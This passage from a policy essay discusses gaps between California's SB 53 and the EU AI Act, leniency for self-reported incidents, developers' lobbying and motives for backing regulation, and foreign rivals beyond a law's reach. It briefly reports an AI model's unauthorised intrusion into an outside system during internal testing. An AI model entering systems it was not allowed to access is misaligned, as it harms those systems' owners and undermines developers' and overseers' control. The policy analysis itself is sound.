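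The AI Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already questioned the law's reach in October. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that exception doesn't clearly apply to a test the developer meant to keep in a closed environment.

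The two laws leave a gap. California's law covers the internal use of models, but its definition of a reportable incident leaves out most harm short of a catastrophe. The EU's law sets a much lower threshold of harm for a serious incident, but it may not apply until a developer releases the model. The July intrusion did too little damage to be reportable under California's law, and it may have happened too early for the EU's law to apply. Legislators could close the gap by requiring developers to report every unauthorised entry into an outside system, whether or not they have released the model.

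Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and the reasons for treating prompt disclosure leniently also apply to public fines. Competition authorities encourage confessions by sparing the first cartel member to come forward. The Commission could likewise reduce fines for developers that report their accidents quickly and fix the cause.

Rivals have useful evidence in such cases. Whether OpenAI was negligent depends partly on which precautions were practical before July, and other developers know what they were doing at the time. They may hesitate to tell investigators because their answers could expose their own failures. Mascellino notes that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. The code should still require them to answer, but let them do so confidentially when a public answer would help an attacker.

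### What developers have done about these laws

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before the governor signed it. According to Winshell (2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*), legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and dropped provisions on safety and liability. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI changed its position and asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

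Political spending on AI regulation has also been large. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act in New York's assembly. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

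In June 2026 OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In August the largest developers met officials at the White House to discuss rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the government was keeping those rules private. They had reason to be, because they couldn't prepare for rules they weren't allowed to read, while the companies at the meeting could try to shape them.

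### Rules that suit the leaders

Leading developers may support regulation because it burdens cheaper rivals. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between moral and self-interested supporters of regulation "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed their legal competition.

The objection has some force in AI. Suppose audits, safety staff and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of sales for the developer that sells $60 billion a year, but 20% for one that sells $100 million. The EU's maximum fine, which is never set below €15 million, is also harder on small firms. A developer with €10 million in sales could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue, while a very large one can lose at most eleven days' sales.

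California's legislators reserved the heavier duties and the fines for large developers. They said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but admitted that such companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk too. If a small firm can build a model as dangerous as a large firm's, both should have to run the same tests, and the government should help the small firm pay for testing instead of exempting it.

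A developer's selfish motive for supporting a law also doesn't make the law bad. If all ten developers in the running example skipped their tests, each would gain 10 units but lose 18, because each of the other nine breaches would harm it by 2. A law that made everyone test would leave each developer 8 units better off. No developer would get this benefit if it were the only one testing, so even a selfish one has a reason to support the law. The public would gain much more, because it bears 22 units of harm from each breach.

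A rule consequentialist therefore judges the law by its effects, whoever supports it. The supporters' motives still matter as evidence, because a company that wants to hurt its rivals will press for details that do so. Several tests help to show whether a developer supports a safety law in good faith:

- The rule should bind the developer at least as tightly as its smaller rivals.
- The developer should have supported it before an accident made support convenient.
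- It should support inspectors, access for auditors and fines that grow with turnover, as well as the duty to publish documents.
- Its lobbying and political spending should match its public statements.
- If it wants a federal law to replace state laws, the federal law should be at least as strict.

SB 53 already applies the last test to incident reports. California may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter.

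OpenAI fails the second test on SB 53 but does better on the first, because the monitoring it asked California to require during training and evaluation would also bind OpenAI. Anthropic passes the second test on SB 53, but it now leads the industry and may gain from rules that slow its rivals. Its promise to admit outside evaluators whether or not others do is better evidence of good faith than its support for a law that binds everyone. But it has weakened its pledge to pause, so legislators shouldn't rely on its good intentions either.

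### Rivals beyond the law's reach

Legislators can change a law to cover developers that are too small for it now, and dangerous things that developers do with models before releasing them. Laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, but the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from one that has no offices or property there. If a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, people can still download them after the company has left the EU market.

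Developers often argue that strict rules at home will let such a rival take the lead. Suppose that nine developers would each commit one breach a year without a law, and that the law stops them all, preventing 270 units of harm a year. The law cannot reach a tenth developer, whose untested models attract some of the others' customers. The harm from the tenth's breaches would have to rise from 40 units a year to 310 before the law did more harm than good. That is unlikely over one year, but it could happen if the law let the tenth take a permanent lead in a technology that was becoming more dangerous.

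Governments can still act on companies within their reach, including those that host the foreign model in the cloud, sell chips to its developer or use the model. A domestic developer can give its own government evidence of the danger, criticise the rival publicly and refuse to deal with it. It should also keep warning the rival about flaws and attacks, and it can send evidence of a breach to the rival's own government, which also has reasons not to want an unsafe model.

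Governments would also need an agreement they can verify. In the popular explainer *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) argues that one country can't successfully slow down alone and describes ways for each to check what the other is doing. Such an agreement would need its own rules for responding to violations, which governments could model on the law of countermeasures.

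Until then, what a developer owes depends on whether fulfilling its duty does any good if the rival doesn't comply. Testing its own model protects the public whatever a foreign company does, so the rival's breach is no excuse for skipping the tests. A promise to slow down may achieve little if the rival speeds ahead, so a developer can reasonably make that promise conditional on proof that the rival is slowing down too, as long as it states the condition in advance and lets someone else judge whether the rival has met it.
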